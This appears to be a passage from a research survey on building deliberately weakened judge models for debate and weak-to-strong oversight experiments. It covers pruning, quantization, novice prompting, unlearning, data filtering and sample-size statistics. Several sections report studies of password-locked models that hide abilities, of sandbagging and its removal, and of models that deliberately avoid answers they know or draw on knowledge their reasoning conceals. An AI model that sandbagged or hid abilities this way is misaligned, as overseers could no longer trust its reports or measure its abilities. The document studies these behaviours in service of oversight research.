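| 60% | 0% | 65.0% | 95.6% | 6.4 |
| 70% | 0% | 49.8% | 15.6% | 2.2 |

Each ability holds up for a while and then drops within a range of 10 or 20 points. Factual recall drops first, then hard mathematics, and much later simpler reasoning. At 70%, the model scores below the 25% expected from guessing on the timing questions, so it is probably failing to produce usable answers. Each figure comes from one run, and a single AIME problem is worth 3.3 points, but this doesn't matter for the large drops.

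At 50%, this model loses more than half its score in hard mathematics but still follows a simple argument almost as well as before. That is close to what a researcher wants in a judge of mathematical debates. The same setting would make the model a poor judge for questions that depend on memory if the aim is to remove only reasoning.

Whether a decline looks sudden also depends on the measurement. In *Beyond Single-Dimensional Compression* (2026), scores on language-understanding tasks stayed within 10% of the original up to 30% sparsity and then fell sharply, while the ability to predict text declined roughly linearly from 10% sparsity onward. A researcher who uses prediction error to decide how much to prune could therefore pass the point where task scores fall sharply without noticing.

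### Forgetting a fact or failing to say it

von Rad, Cao and Geiger (2026), in *UniComp*, reached the opposite conclusion about facts. When they deleted half the weights of Llama-3.1-8B with Wanda, a pruning method that weighs each weight by the size of its input, the model kept 84% of its score on knowledge tests and 40% on reasoning tests. They call this a knowledge bias.

Part of the disagreement comes from the tests. The knowledge tests in *UniComp* are multiple-choice, so their scores include points earned by guessing. On MMLU, accuracy fell from 61.4% to 40.6%. After subtracting the 25% expected from guessing, (40.6 − 25) / (61.4 − 25), or about 43%, of the original performance remained. On GSM8K, which needs no such correction, only 25% remained. Reasoning still declined more than knowledge, but the gap is much smaller than the uncorrected scores suggest.

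A multiple-choice question also shows the model the right answer. In *The Benchmark Illusion*, Wen, Sun and colleagues (2026) asked Qwen3-8B the same questions with and without options, in nine languages, before and after deleting half its weights with Wanda. As a share of the accuracy it could have lost, the model lost 21% when it had to produce the answer, 10% when it saw four candidates and had to write out the right one, and 5% when the experimenters compared the probabilities it assigned to the options.

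The missing answers were often easy to recover. When the pruned model could still recognise an answer that it no longer produced, the answer's first token typically ranked third or fourth among all possible next tokens. Pruning lowered the accuracy of the model's single best answer by 9.1 points, but it lowered the chance of finding the right answer in ten samples by only 0.7 points. One worked example in the prompt reduced the drop in Swahili from 23.5 points to 5.5. Smaller Qwen models more often lost the ability to recognise the answer as well.

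A pruned judge's accuracy when answering questions alone can be a seriously misleading baseline for debate. In a debate, the two sides show the judge the candidate answers, which may be enough to restore much of the ability it lost to pruning. The debate would then appear to close a large capability gap when a plain list of options would have done the same. The right baseline is the judge's accuracy when it sees the two answers without any arguments. A pruned model that has to write its own labels or critiques doesn't get the help of seeing candidate answers.

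Compression damages a model's knowledge of rare facts more than its knowledge of common ones. Ning, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *ACE-Compression*, compared six models before and after compression and found that pruned models lost more of their knowledge about particular characters than of their general academic knowledge. Compression damages exact memory even more. In *Bits and Memories* (2026), a model with 410 million weights lost slightly under half of its general capability when compressed to 4 bits, but nearly three quarters of its ability to recite training text.

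Ning and colleagues also found that compressed models often followed individual instructions but failed to satisfy all of them in the same reply. In *UniComp*, 4-bit quantization preserved 89–100% of Llama-3.1-8B's instruction-following score, while deleting half the weights with Wanda preserved 73%. When von Rad and colleagues made Wanda delete exactly two of every four neighbouring weights, a pattern that suits some hardware, it preserved only 44%. Both versions deleted half the weights, so the share deleted does not by itself determine how much pruning weakens the model.

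### Reading and learning from the prompt

A judge gets much of what it needs from its prompt, such as the rules, some examples and the debate. Learning a task from examples in the prompt, known as in-context learning, seems to withstand quantization and pruning fairly well. *The Cost of Down-Scaling Language Models* (2023) found that pruning damages the recall of facts before it damages in-context learning. *Can Compressed LLMs Truly Act?* (2025) found that quantization and pruning had little effect on learning from a few examples in models above 7B, although both made it harder to find information in a long text.

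The effect of quantization on long-text performance varies greatly between models. *Does quantization affect models' performance on long-context tasks?* (2025) reports that the same 4-bit format reduced the accuracy of Llama-3.1 70B by 59% on a multilingual test with very long inputs, but slightly improved that of Qwen-2.5 72B. A researcher who tests a setting on one model can't assume it will have a similar effect on another of about the same size.

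Pilots on small models are also risky because larger models may compensate less for the same damage. In *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026) studied the attention heads that retrieve a name from earlier in the prompt, such as those that help a model continue "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". They disabled enough of these heads to remove the same amount of support for the right name in models of different sizes. Other parts of the network made up for the whole loss in a model with 410 million weights, but about three quarters of it reached the output in a model with 12 billion. Compressing the heads gave the same pattern.

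Zhou and colleagues found that larger models tolerate quantization better, but they compressed whole models to the same number of bits, which introduces smaller errors in larger models. Gupta and colleagues compared equal amounts of damage to one mechanism, so the two findings don't necessarily conflict.

### Long reasoning

Compression most easily damages a model's ability to reason through long problems, and general tests often miss the damage. Lian, Krichene and colleagues (2026), in *Quantization Inflates Reasoning*, compressed Qwen3-4B to 3 bits with AWQ. Its average on three general tests fell from 63.7% to 60.3%, but its score on AIME 2025 fell from 76.7% to 20.0%. When compressed to 3 bits with GPTQ instead, the model scored 63.3% on AIME 2025.

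The compressed models also wrote much more. The AWQ copy's reasoning was on average almost four times as long as the original's, and on one set of simple programming tasks it grew from about 4,700 tokens to 49,600. *Quantized Reasoning Models Think They Need to Think Longer* (2026) suggests that the extra reasoning contributes to the errors. If so, limiting a quantized judge's reasoning could make it more accurate, and a researcher who used both methods to weaken a supervisor could get a stronger one than expected.

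Pruning can make a model repeat itself. *Reasoning Again with a Quarter of the Experts* (2026) studied a model made up of many specialised subnetworks, called experts, and removed three quarters of them. On 44 of 120 problems, the pruned model repeated itself word for word until it ran out of tokens, which the unpruned model never did. Stopping these loops and sampling a new answer raised the number of solved problems on another set from 89 to 104 out of 130. A judge that loops returns no verdict, so researchers have to decide in advance whether to count that as an error, an abstention or a reason to try again.

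Removing whole layers is the crudest of these methods. Wang, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *When Fewer Layers Break More Chains*, found that Qwen3-8B's MMLU score declined gradually as they removed layers, but its AIME score collapsed after the first removal and was near zero once they had removed 10% of the layers. With two or three layers removed, giving the model more thinking tokens no longer helped much. Fine-tuning on 10,000 worked solutions recovered part of the loss but did not restore the benefit of longer thinking. Layer removal therefore offers perhaps two or three levels of weakness for a supervisor that has to reason at length.

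Those settings do not even form a reliable order, because layers differ in what they contribute. In *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning*, Shrestha, Shrestha and colleagues (2026) removed one layer at a time from three models. Removing some layers made almost no difference, while removing others ruined performance on mathematics or code but left summaries largely intact. Without certain middle layers, Llama-3.1-8B often failed at sums such as (7 + 5) − 6 even when it only had to produce the first token of the answer, so rambling or repetition cannot fully explain the damage.

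When Shrestha and colleagues removed a quarter of the Llama model's layers, its GSM8K score fell from 79.3% to 0.9%. Retraining all the remaining weights on the original model's solutions raised the score to 51.5%. Researchers could also vary the amount of retraining, which would give them finer control over the supervisor's ability than the number of layers does, but retraining would also teach the supervisor to imitate the solutions of the model it was cut from.

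## Training or prompting a model to be weaker

Noise and compression damage a whole model, and researchers find out only afterwards which abilities it has lost. Prompts and further training let researchers choose which ability to weaken. They can ask the model to act as a novice, train it to imitate a weaker model, or remove its knowledge of a subject. Any of these methods can lower a test score, but often the model still has the ability and does not show it.

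### Asking a model to play a novice

*"Act Like a 5th Grader" is Not Enough* (Balog and Bakken, 2026) compared reading-test answers from 2,359 Norwegian children in grades 4 to 6 with six language models' answers to the same questions. The prompt told the models to answer as a typical 10- to 11-year-old would, and added that the student might not always answer correctly. The children got about 69% of the questions right. The models got between 95.6% and 98.5%, and one of the newest, Gemini-3.7-Flash, scored highest.

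A more specific prompt works better with some models. In *Can LLMs Simulate Personas with Reversed Performance?*, Senthil Kumar, Yan and colleagues (2025) prompted seven models to answer 100 GSM8K problems as a middle-school student who makes careless errors, misreads questions and counts on their fingers. In a separate condition, each model also reviewed its answers and revised them to fit the role better.

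| Model | No role | Weak student | Weak student, revised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3.1-8B | 75.0% | 46.3% | 46.0% |
| Llama3.1-70B | 91.6% | 79.3% | 49.7% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 99.0% | 74.0% | 27.0% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 76.7% | 75.0% | 75.3% |
| GPT-4-turbo | 96.6% | 92.0% | 90.7% |
| GPT-4o | 97.6% | 79.3% | 74.0% |
| OpenAI o1 | 99.0% | 99.0% | 99.0% |

When prompted to act as a weak student, the reasoning model o1 clearly changed its writing style but still reached the right answers, so someone who only skimmed its transcripts might think the prompt had worked. Claude's score fell sharply, but mostly during revision, when it must have changed many correct answers to wrong ones. The wording of the prompt also had unpredictable effects. Adding an example of a weak student's answer raised Claude's score in the role from 74.0% to 93.3%, which suggests that it is hard to control how much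 a prompt weakens a model.

*Toward a Benchmark for Controllable Simulation of Imperfect Students* (Apartsin, Sason and Aperstein, 2026) reports the most successful attempt to choose a model's weaknesses by prompting. The prompts listed the mathematical skills that a pupil had and lacked. The requested accuracy was 1 for each skill the pupil had and 0 for each skill the pupil lacked. When the prompt included both instructions and worked examples, the typical difference between requested and observed accuracy on each skill was 0.08 for grade 4 and 0.12 for grade 5. With only one of the two, it was between 0.46 and 0.59.

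However, a pupil who knew nothing about fractions would get about 25% of the four-option questions right by guessing, so a requested accuracy of 0 does not describe ignorance. Claude, when told that it lacked this skill, got none right in grade 4. The instructions asked for consistent mistakes, and the easiest way to make them is to work out the answer and then avoid it. A judge that does this does not meet the requirement that a supervisor try to get the answer right.

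Simulated novices also don't sound like real ones. *Large Language Models as Students Who Think Aloud* (2026) compared models' imitations of novices reasoning aloud with what real learners said. It reports that the models were more coherent, wordier and more focused on reaching a solution, and that giving them more context made this worse. Used as a judge, such a model would show very little of the confusion that a debate protocol for confused judges is meant to address.

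Balog and Bakken got much closer to the children's scores by restricting the model's memory than by telling it to act like a child. The model first picked out at most four facts from the text. The program then deleted the text, and the model answered from those facts alone. For Llama-3.3-70B, this reduced the gap between its score and the children's average from 27.9 percentage points to 3.7. Choosing the facts at random worked about as well, so most of the reduction came from the limit itself. Restricting memory this way is a form of withholding information.

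### Knowledge that leaks into the role

A prompt changes what a model writes, but the knowledge stays in its weights and can still affect its answers. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Simulated Ignorance Fails* by asking nine models to estimate the probability of events, some of which had happened before the models' training data ended. The prompt told them to use only what was known before January 2023. A model that fully obeyed should forecast the older events no better than events it could not have read about. The instruction removed 48% of the models' advantage on the older events.

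To check whether the later events were simply harder to predict, Li and colleagues compared two models on questions from the last quarter of 2024, a period covered by the training data of DeepSeek-V3.2 but not that of GPT-5.1. They scored each forecast by the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome. Lower scores are better, and always answering 50% gives 0.25. DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 0.136 and GPT-5.1 scored 0.204. GPT-5.1 did slightly better on events too recent for either model's training data, so general ability does not explain the difference.

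Reading the models' reasoning would not have revealed the leak. Models trained specifically to reason kept a larger advantage on the older events than the others did (0.097 compared with 0.067), yet 98.8% of their written reasoning did not mention anything after the cutoff date.

A model's knowledge can affect the opinions it gives when playing someone less informed. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Ignore What They Know?*, asked models playing poorly informed consumers to rate obscure products, ingredients and organisations from 1 to 7. They paired each real item with an invented one that looked similar, such as psyllium husk with "Psyllyer humb". The prompt stated that the consumer had never heard of the item. The models never claimed to know a real item when asked directly, in 96 questions to each of two models. But they rated real items with a good reputation 0.32 points higher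 than the invented ones, and hazardous household chemicals 0.57 points lower.

Suppose a judge model plays a layperson in a debate about a drug. When asked about the drug without the debate, it answers that it doesn't know. It then sides with the correct debater, partly because of what it learned in training, but the experimenters attribute the result to the debate. Measuring the judge's unaided score does not rule this out, because the role may suppress its knowledge when it answers alone but not when it judges the debate. A better test is to replace the drug's name with a made-up one and leave the arguments unchanged. If the judge then picks the same side less often, its own knowledge was helping it.

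### Imitating a weaker model

Fine-tuning can lower a model's performance more reliably than a role can. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, trained strong models to answer like weak ones unless the prompt contained a password. The training data had two halves:

D = {(x, y) : y from the weak model} ∪ {(password + x + password, y) : y from the strong model}

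In a coding task, a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model learned to imitate the poor programs written by Pythia-1B, and wrote good ones only when the prompt contained a password. Another task was to explain what is wrong with a piece of code, which is close to what a supervisor does.

Training a strong model to imitate a weaker one may be more useful than making the weaker model the supervisor. A model as small as Pythia-1B could not follow a debate, but a strong model trained to imitate it could in principle copy its errors on one task and keep the ability to read a long exchange and follow instructions. The password also lets researchers test the same weights with and without the handicap.

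The weakness is hard to confine to particular kinds of problem. Greenblatt and colleagues found that it spread to kinds they had not included in the training. When they used a separate password for each kind, the models became worse at telling when to perform well, especially if the kinds were hard to distinguish, such as easy and difficult mathematics problems. A researcher who wants a judge that fails only on hard problems may therefore get one that fails on easy ones too.

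The hidden ability is also very easy to restore. On tasks with long answers, fine-tuning on a single good example without the password often restored most of it. MMLU took a few hundred examples, probably because a one-letter answer contains much less information. Examples from one subject often restored performance in others. Even training on the weak model's own answers slightly raised accuracy on two of four tasks.

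This is a serious problem for weak-to-strong training because fine-tuning the supervisor on correct answers would undo the imitation. As with weight noise, the weakening has to come after any fine-tuning, and the weights must then stay fixed.

A weakened judge may also regain its abilities if it keeps learning during the experiment, even from a poor training signal. *Removing Sandbagging in LLMs by Training with Weak Supervision* trained models to underperform, then tried to restore their abilities using only a weak supervisor. This worked reliably when the researchers fine-tuned the models on the supervisor's examples before using reinforcement learning. The Decoder's *Researchers may have found a way to stop AI models* reports that the models recovered 88–99% of full performance, even with the small model Llama-8B as supervisor.

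### When a perfect imitation still hides the ability

Training a model to imitate a weaker one may not weaken it lastingly, even when the match is almost exact. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) trained one small model on all four arithmetic operations and another on addition and subtraction only. They then trained the first model to reproduce the second's output probabilities, including its failures at multiplication and division, until the two were nearly indistinguishable. When they fine-tuned both on multiplication and division, the imitator learned much faster than the model that had never been trained on them.

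They also trained a third model, with random starting weights, to reproduce the same outputs. It then learned multiplication about as slowly as the model that had never seen it. So the imitator's advantage came from its old weights, which still contained something useful for multiplication even though its behaviour didn't show it.

A researcher can test whether a weakened supervisor has lost a skill by fine-tuning a copy of it on examples of that skill and comparing its progress with that of a similar model that never had the skill. A test score taken before fine-tuning cannot distinguish the two models.

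Developers worried about misuse need a dangerous ability to be removed rather than hidden, because an attacker can fine-tune any model whose weights are public. A researcher controls the supervisor, so a hidden ability may do no harm if the weights stay fixed. But the supervisor also reads text from the model it supervises, and Greenblatt and colleagues made no special effort to stop prompts from unlocking their models. A debater trained to win could find wording that unlocks the supervisor by chance. Adding noise to a supervisor that is already imitating a weaker model could also bring the ability back, as it did in models that underperformed on purpose.

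### Unlearning a subject after training

Unlearning is further training intended to remove particular knowledge from a trained model and keep the rest. Song, Guo and Lin (2026), in *Simulating Novice Students Using Machine Unlearning and Relearning in Large Language Models*, used it to turn Mistral-7B into a beginner in Python. They trained the model away from the correct answers to some of the questions about 16 programming concepts, varying the share from 10% to 50%. The original model answered about 85% of test questions correctly. Accuracy was about 75% when they used 10% of the questions and below 50% when they used 40% or more.

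That is unusually fine control over one subject, but the training taught the model misconceptions rather than just removing knowledge, because it replaced each correct answer with three plausible wrong ones. When asked why a Python programmer would link a new error message to the original one, a lightly unlearned model explained fluently that this hides the original from attackers. Linking them actually shows both messages. A judge like this might resist a correct argument that an uninformed judge would accept. According to the paper's abstract, the method produces more novice-like answers than prompting does, but the paper leaves a comparison with prompting to future work.

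Unlearning can also damage related skills. In the arithmetic experiments by Lee, Foote and colleagues, a method that makes the model maximally uncertain about the unwanted material left the model with 1.3% accuracy on multiplication and division and 80% on addition and subtraction. RMU, which pushes the model's activations on unwanted material in a random direction, left it with accuracies of 6.8% and 62%, respectively.

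To make the loss last, they trained a new network on the unlearned model's outputs. A cheaper version starts from a damaged copy of the unlearned model:

θ′ = (1 − α)θ + αβN

Here θ stands for the unlearned weights, N for random weights and β for their scale. α sets how much of the old weights is replaced, from none at 0 to all at 1. The copy then learns to reproduce the unlearned model's outputs. A higher α makes the ability harder to relearn but takes more computing power. At the strongest setting, the copy resisted relearning as well as a model retrained without the unwanted data, using 60–80% of the computing power of retraining.

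### Keeping a subject out of training

Developers can avoid leftover knowledge by filtering the pretraining data. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) removed texts on biology with possible military or terrorist uses. The resulting models kept their general abilities and resisted attempts to restore the removed knowledge with up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) removed medical knowledge by filtering individual tokens, which harmed other abilities less than filtering whole documents. Filtering had a greater effect on larger models, and the largest learned medicine as inefficiently as if they had 7,000 times less computing power for it.

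Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, went further by regularly training the model to predict medical text worse while it learned everything else. Bringing a model with one billion weights up to the level of an unfiltered one then took over 20 times as much medical text as after filtering alone.

Filtering depends on finding the relevant texts, and a biology fact can turn up in an article about cooking. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, a project from Anthropic's fellowship programme, instead let the model read everything but steered biology into a small set of weights that they could delete. The method is a variant of gradient routing, which its inventors thought might be useful for scalable oversight, according to *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026). It works as follows:

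1. Before training, the researchers reserve a small part of every layer for biology. In a model with 254 million weights, this was one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 4,096 units in the feed-forward network.
2. When the model reads a Wikipedia article labelled as biology, it uses all its weights, but training changes only the reserved ones.
3. For a tenth of the other articles, the reserved weights are switched off, so that the rest of the network learns to manage without them.
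4. On all remaining articles, some of which contain unlabelled biology, training proceeds normally.
5. After training, the researchers set the reserved weights to zero.

Unlabelled biology in step 4 does little harm. By then the reserved weights already handle such material, so the unlabelled text mostly changes those weights, and its effects are removed when they are deleted. Shilov and colleagues measured this in a separate model trained on English and Spanish stories, where Spanish was the language to remove and 144 million Spanish tokens were left unlabelled. After deletion, the model was only as good at Spanish as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens, or 0.7% of the number left unlabelled.

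After deletion, the Wikipedia model predicted biology text less well than either of two filtered models. One filter removed only biology articles, and the other also removed medicine, chemistry and earth science. On general topics, the Wikipedia model predicted text about as well as an ordinary model trained with 5% less computing power. On medicine and the other neighbouring subjects, it performed between the two filtered models. The table shows how much biology text each model needed to catch up with an ordinary one.

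| Method | Tokens needed to relearn biology |
|---|---|
| Unlearning with RMU | 13 million |
| Filtering out biology | 85 million |
| Filtering out biology and related subjects | 92 million |
| Deleting the reserved weights | 92 million |

Nobody has used any of these models as a judge. They are too small for exam scores to be meaningful, so the results measure only how well they predict text.

Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) extended the idea to several subjects and to models of up to 5 billion weights in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*. Each subject gets its own removable module. One of their models had modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, so switching them on and off gives 16 versions. A researcher could have a version with the virology module argue before a judge that differs only in lacking that module.

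How much a deletion removes depends on how distinctive the subject is. Roland and colleagues removed story topics, such as deadlines, from a small model trained on children's stories. The model then predicted stories on a removed topic as well as an ordinary model 61% of the way through training. A model that had never seen the topic matched an ordinary model at 65%, so the deletion had worked, and most of the remaining ability came from other stories. On realistic subjects, deletion removed more ability from larger models.

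### Matching the method to the missing ability

| Method | Effect on other abilities | Is the ability gone? | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novice prompt | Depends on model and wording | No | Almost none |
| Imitating a weaker model | Weakness spreads to similar tasks | No | One fine-tuning run |
| Unlearning | Can damage related skills | Usually not | One fine-tuning run |
| Unlearning, then training a damaged copy | Inherits the damage from unlearning | Largely | 60–80% of retraining |
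| Filtering | Small, apart from related subjects | Yes, if the filter finds the texts | One pretraining run per supervisor |
| Removable weights | Small, apart from related subjects | About as much as with filtering | One pretraining run for several supervisors |

To create a supervisor that lacks expertise, the best choice is to filter the training data or use removable weights. Both methods remove knowledge of a subject but leave a model that reads competently and can still learn from an explanation in the prompt. A judge needs this ability, though Shilov and colleagues list it as a weakness because an attacker could supply the missing facts. Few researchers can afford to pretrain a model, but *Deep Ignorance* released its models, which could serve as judges without specialist knowledge of biology. Otherwise, unlearning is acceptable if the researcher freezes the weights afterwards and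 checks that the model has become uninformed rather than misinformed.

None of these methods removes reasoning skill well. Examples of a narrow skill like multiplication are easy to recognise, but general reasoning appears in almost every kind of text, so there is no set of documents to filter out and no obvious part of the training to confine to removable weights. Prompting the model to act as a novice is the worst option, because the models that reason best may ignore the prompt or make mistakes on purpose. Training the supervisor to imitate a weaker model's full written judgements is more promising, provided it receives no further training, but a token limit is usually simpler.

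## Setting and measuring the size of the gap

The same dose can ruin one model and barely affect another, so a researcher who wants a supervisor of a chosen ability has to test copies at several doses and use their scores to choose the dose.

Suppose a strong model can tell correct from incorrect solutions to mathematics problems 85% of the time, and the researcher wants a supervisor that manages 65%, which is a gap of 20 points. Half of the solutions are correct, so guessing would score 50%. The procedure has five steps:

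1. Fix the task and the supervisor's role. This supervisor will judge solutions, so the researcher measures judging, with the same prompt, token limit and number of votes as in the main experiment.
2. Measure the strong model and the unweakened version of the supervisor on the same questions.
3. Sweep the dose by testing copies at several levels, with several random seeds at each level.
4. Interpolate between the two levels whose scores lie on either side of the target.
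5. Confirm the score on questions that played no part in choosing the dose.

The table shows invented results for step 3, with noise in arbitrary units and 500 solutions for each copy to judge.

| Dose | Seed A | Seed B | Seed C | Seed D | Seed E | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 83% | 84% | 81% | 82% | 85% | 83% |
| 2 | 76% | 79% | 71% | 80% | 74% | 76% |
| 3 | 62% | 70% | 55% | 66% | 57% | 62% |
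| 4 | 53% | 58% | 50% | 54% | 50% | 53% |

The average crosses 65% between doses 2 and 3:

2 + (76 − 65) / (76 − 62) ≈ 2.8

At that dose, though, the five copies would range from about 58% (seed C) to 72% (seed B). If every supervisor has to score 65%, the researcher must interpolate separately for each seed, which gives doses from about 2.4 for C to 3.4 for B. This works only if the researcher keeps each seed's random draw fixed and changes only its scale. Interpolation also assumes that ability falls fairly evenly between two doses. Where it drops suddenly, the researcher needs to test more doses in between.

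The sweep selects copies partly for their luck, which is why step 5 needs fresh questions. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions in a test as a random sample from a much larger set. If a model gets a share p of n independent questions right, the standard error of its score is:

√(p(1 − p) / n) = √(0.65 × 0.35 / 500) ≈ 0.021

A supervisor that scores 65% on 500 fresh questions has a standard error of 2.1 points, so its true accuracy is probably between 61% and 69%. Narrowing that range to two points either way would take about 2,200 questions. If the score misses the target, the researcher can adjust the dose, but then needs another fresh set of questions, because reusing the first would make it part of the sweep.

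The strong model's 85% has a standard error of 1.6 points, so if the two models had answered different questions, the gap would have a standard error of √(2.1² + 1.6²) ≈ 2.7 points. Miller recommends giving both models the same questions and analysing the difference on each one, because models tend to find the same questions hard. If only the strong model is right on 110 of the 500 solutions and only the supervisor is right on 10, the gap is still 20 points, but its standard error is 2.0 points. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) extends this approach to more than two models, which is useful for a sweep.

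The number of questions a study needs depends on the size of the difference it has to detect. *evalci* (2026), a software library, calculates how many give an 80% chance of detecting a given difference. By the usual approximation, about 70 questions per model are enough to show that a supervisor with 65% accuracy is weaker than a model with 85%. Telling apart two supervisors with 65% and 70% accuracy takes nearly 1,400 per model.

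Miller also warns against lowering a model's temperature, which controls how randomly it picks its words, just to get steadier scores, because this changes the behaviour being tested and can even make the average less precise. Researchers should test a supervisor at the temperature they will use in the experiment. If the supervisor gives its verdict immediately, they can score the probability it assigns to the right verdict, which varies less than a score based on one sampled verdict.

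### Why 15 questions are not enough

A copy that gets 10 of 15 questions right scores 67%, which is close to the target, but the test is too small to measure its accuracy precisely. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) recommends the Wilson interval for small tests like this. Here it runs from about 42% to 85%, so the copy could be guessing or almost as good as the unweakened model. The more common interval, based on the standard error above, is too narrow for small tests. In the paper's simulations with 100 questions, intervals that should have contained the true accuracy 95% of the time did so only 92.5% of the time. For a model that gets every question right, the common interval has zero width.

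Averaging repeated runs on the same 15 questions removes only the randomness in the model's answers. Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025), in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, ran nine reasoning models 20 times each and found that scores on small mathematics tests varied between runs with a standard deviation of 5 to 15 points. They recommend averaging at least ten runs. *VANTAGE-Bench* (2026) reports that one model's scores varied by less than half a point over three runs, but warns against using this figure to decide whether two models differ, because every run used the same questions.

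Miller calculates that if a model's chance of success is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across questions, unlimited repeats remove at most two thirds of the variance. On 15 such questions, the standard error would fall from 12.9 points to 7.5 at best. Nobody could therefore choose a precise dose of noise from the experiment on 15 AIME problems, however many times the model attempted them.

Adding noise seeds does not make up for a short test, because each seed makes a different supervisor and the study needs enough questions to measure every one.

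Even 500 questions can be too few if they come in groups. QuALITY asks several questions about each story, and a model that misunderstands a story may get all of them wrong. In Miller's analysis of DROP, another reading test, accounting for questions that share a passage raised the standard error from 0.44 to 1.34. With the same inflation, 500 questions would give only about as much precision as 54 independent ones. It is better to spread the questions over many stories, with only a few about each.

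### Small gaps make PGR unreliable

The smaller the gap, the less precisely researchers can measure the performance gap recovered (PGR), the share of the gap that a strong model closes when it learns from the supervisor's labels. Suppose the supervisor scores 65%, the ceiling is 85% and the trained student scores 75%, for a PGR of 0.5. If sampling error raises the student's measured score by 2 points, the PGR rises to 12/20 = 0.6. If the supervisor instead scores 80% and the student 82.5%, the gap is only 5 points, and the same error raises the PGR from 0.5 to 4.5/5 = 0.9.

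The supervisor's score and the ceiling also contain errors. For small errors e in the student's score s, the weak supervisor's score w and the ceiling c:

error in PGR ≈ (e_s − (1 − PGR) × e_w − PGR × e_c) / (c − w)

With 500 questions and independent errors, the standard error of the PGR is about 0.12 in the first case and 0.42 in the second. In the second case, a PGR of 0.5 is compatible both with a student that learned nothing beyond its supervisor and with one that reached the ceiling. Testing all three models on the same questions would usually reduce these standard errors, but differences between training runs would increase them.

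One supervisor with a very small gap can distort the average PGR across several supervisors. Suppose one supervisor leaves a gap of 20 points and the student closes 10 of them, while another appears to leave a gap of 1 point and the student gains 3. The PGRs are 0.5 and 3.0, which average to a meaningless 1.75. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023) recommends averaging the scores first and then taking the ratio, which here gives 6.5/10.5 ≈ 0.62.

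### Solving, judging and criticising

A precise score is still of little use if it measures the wrong skill. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* tested five pairs of models on programming problems and on ARC-AGI-2, a set of coloured-grid pattern puzzles. In each pair, the stronger model proposed a solution, and another copy of it acted as a critic that could agree or disagree. The weaker model then judged whether the solution was correct. For comparison, the proposer also defended its solution to the judge without a critic. This form of consultancy is fairer than the one in the hidden-story experiments, because no model had to argue for an answer it had not chosen.

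Elasky and colleagues scored the judges by macro-F1. For each class of answers, correct and incorrect, the F1 score is:

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

TP is the number of answers the judge correctly puts in the class, FP the number it wrongly puts there, and FN the number it misses. Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for the two classes. As with the MCC in the DeepMind experiment, a judge that accepts almost everything gets a low score. For example, if 70 of 100 solutions are correct and a judge accepts them all, its macro-F1 is only 0.41.

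The table gives the share of problems each model could solve alone, the gain in macro-F1 from debate over consultancy, and how often judges did their own checking when they reached a correct verdict. The first, fourth and fifth pairs worked on code, and the others on ARC-AGI-2.

| Debaters | Judge | Debaters solve | Judge solves | Gain from debate | Checking in consultancy | Checking in debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
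| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | 73.7% | 65.2% | 14.0 points | 99% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | 62.5% | 12.5% | 14.0 points | 88% | 91% |
| Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.5 | 60.5% | 28.8% | 15.7 points | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | 67.7% | 59.0% | 1.4 points | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | 65.2% | 52.0% | −0.2 points | 67% | 53% |

The gap in solving ability does not predict where debate helps. Two of the coding pairs had almost the same gap (8.5 and 8.7 points), yet debate produced a 14-point gain in one and no significant gain in the other. Debate also produced a 14-point gain with the two Gemini models, which were 50 points apart.

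Elasky and colleagues attribute the difference to two conditions. The critic has to classify solutions better than the judge does without a critique, and the judge has to check the critic's claims rather than just summarise them. Both conditions held in the first three pairs. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, within the margin of error, and the judges checked less after seeing a critique. Because both conditions failed together, the experiment cannot show whether either failure alone would have prevented a gain. Five pairs is also a small sample for deriving a rule, and the two null results rule out only gains larger than about 3 to 5 points.

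In another test, which comes close to a dose sweep, Elasky and colleagues kept the first pair's debates and replaced the Qwen3.5-35B judge with the 122B model. The judge's macro-F1 rose from 0.66 to 0.80 on solutions alone and from 0.69 to 0.81 after consultancy, but only from 0.83 to 0.84 after debate, so debate's advantage over consultancy shrank from 14.0 points to 3.3. If a researcher weakened the 122B judge in small steps, debate might therefore appear more and more helpful simply because the judge's performance without a critic was falling. At some dose the judge would presumably become unable to check the critic's claims and the benefit would disappear, but nobody has measured how the benefit changes with dose.

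The judge's prompt affects the gap too. The original prompt included instructions to distrust the proposer's defence and work through an example. Without these and similar instructions, the 35B judge did better in consultancy, and the gain from debate fell from 14.0 points to 7.3. A researcher who changes the prompt after calibration has to measure the gap again.

A critic needs yet another set of skills. *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* had Qwen3-1.7B, which solved 40% of 60 AIME problems by itself, critique answers by Qwen3-8B. After the stronger model revised its answers, its score rose from 71.7% to 75.0%, a gain of only two problems. The stronger model was not also tested revising without a critique, so revision alone might have produced the gain. On IFEval, a test of following instructions, critiques by a small Phi-4 model raised a larger one's score much more, from 61.6% to 72.1%,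 though revision alone might explain that gain too.

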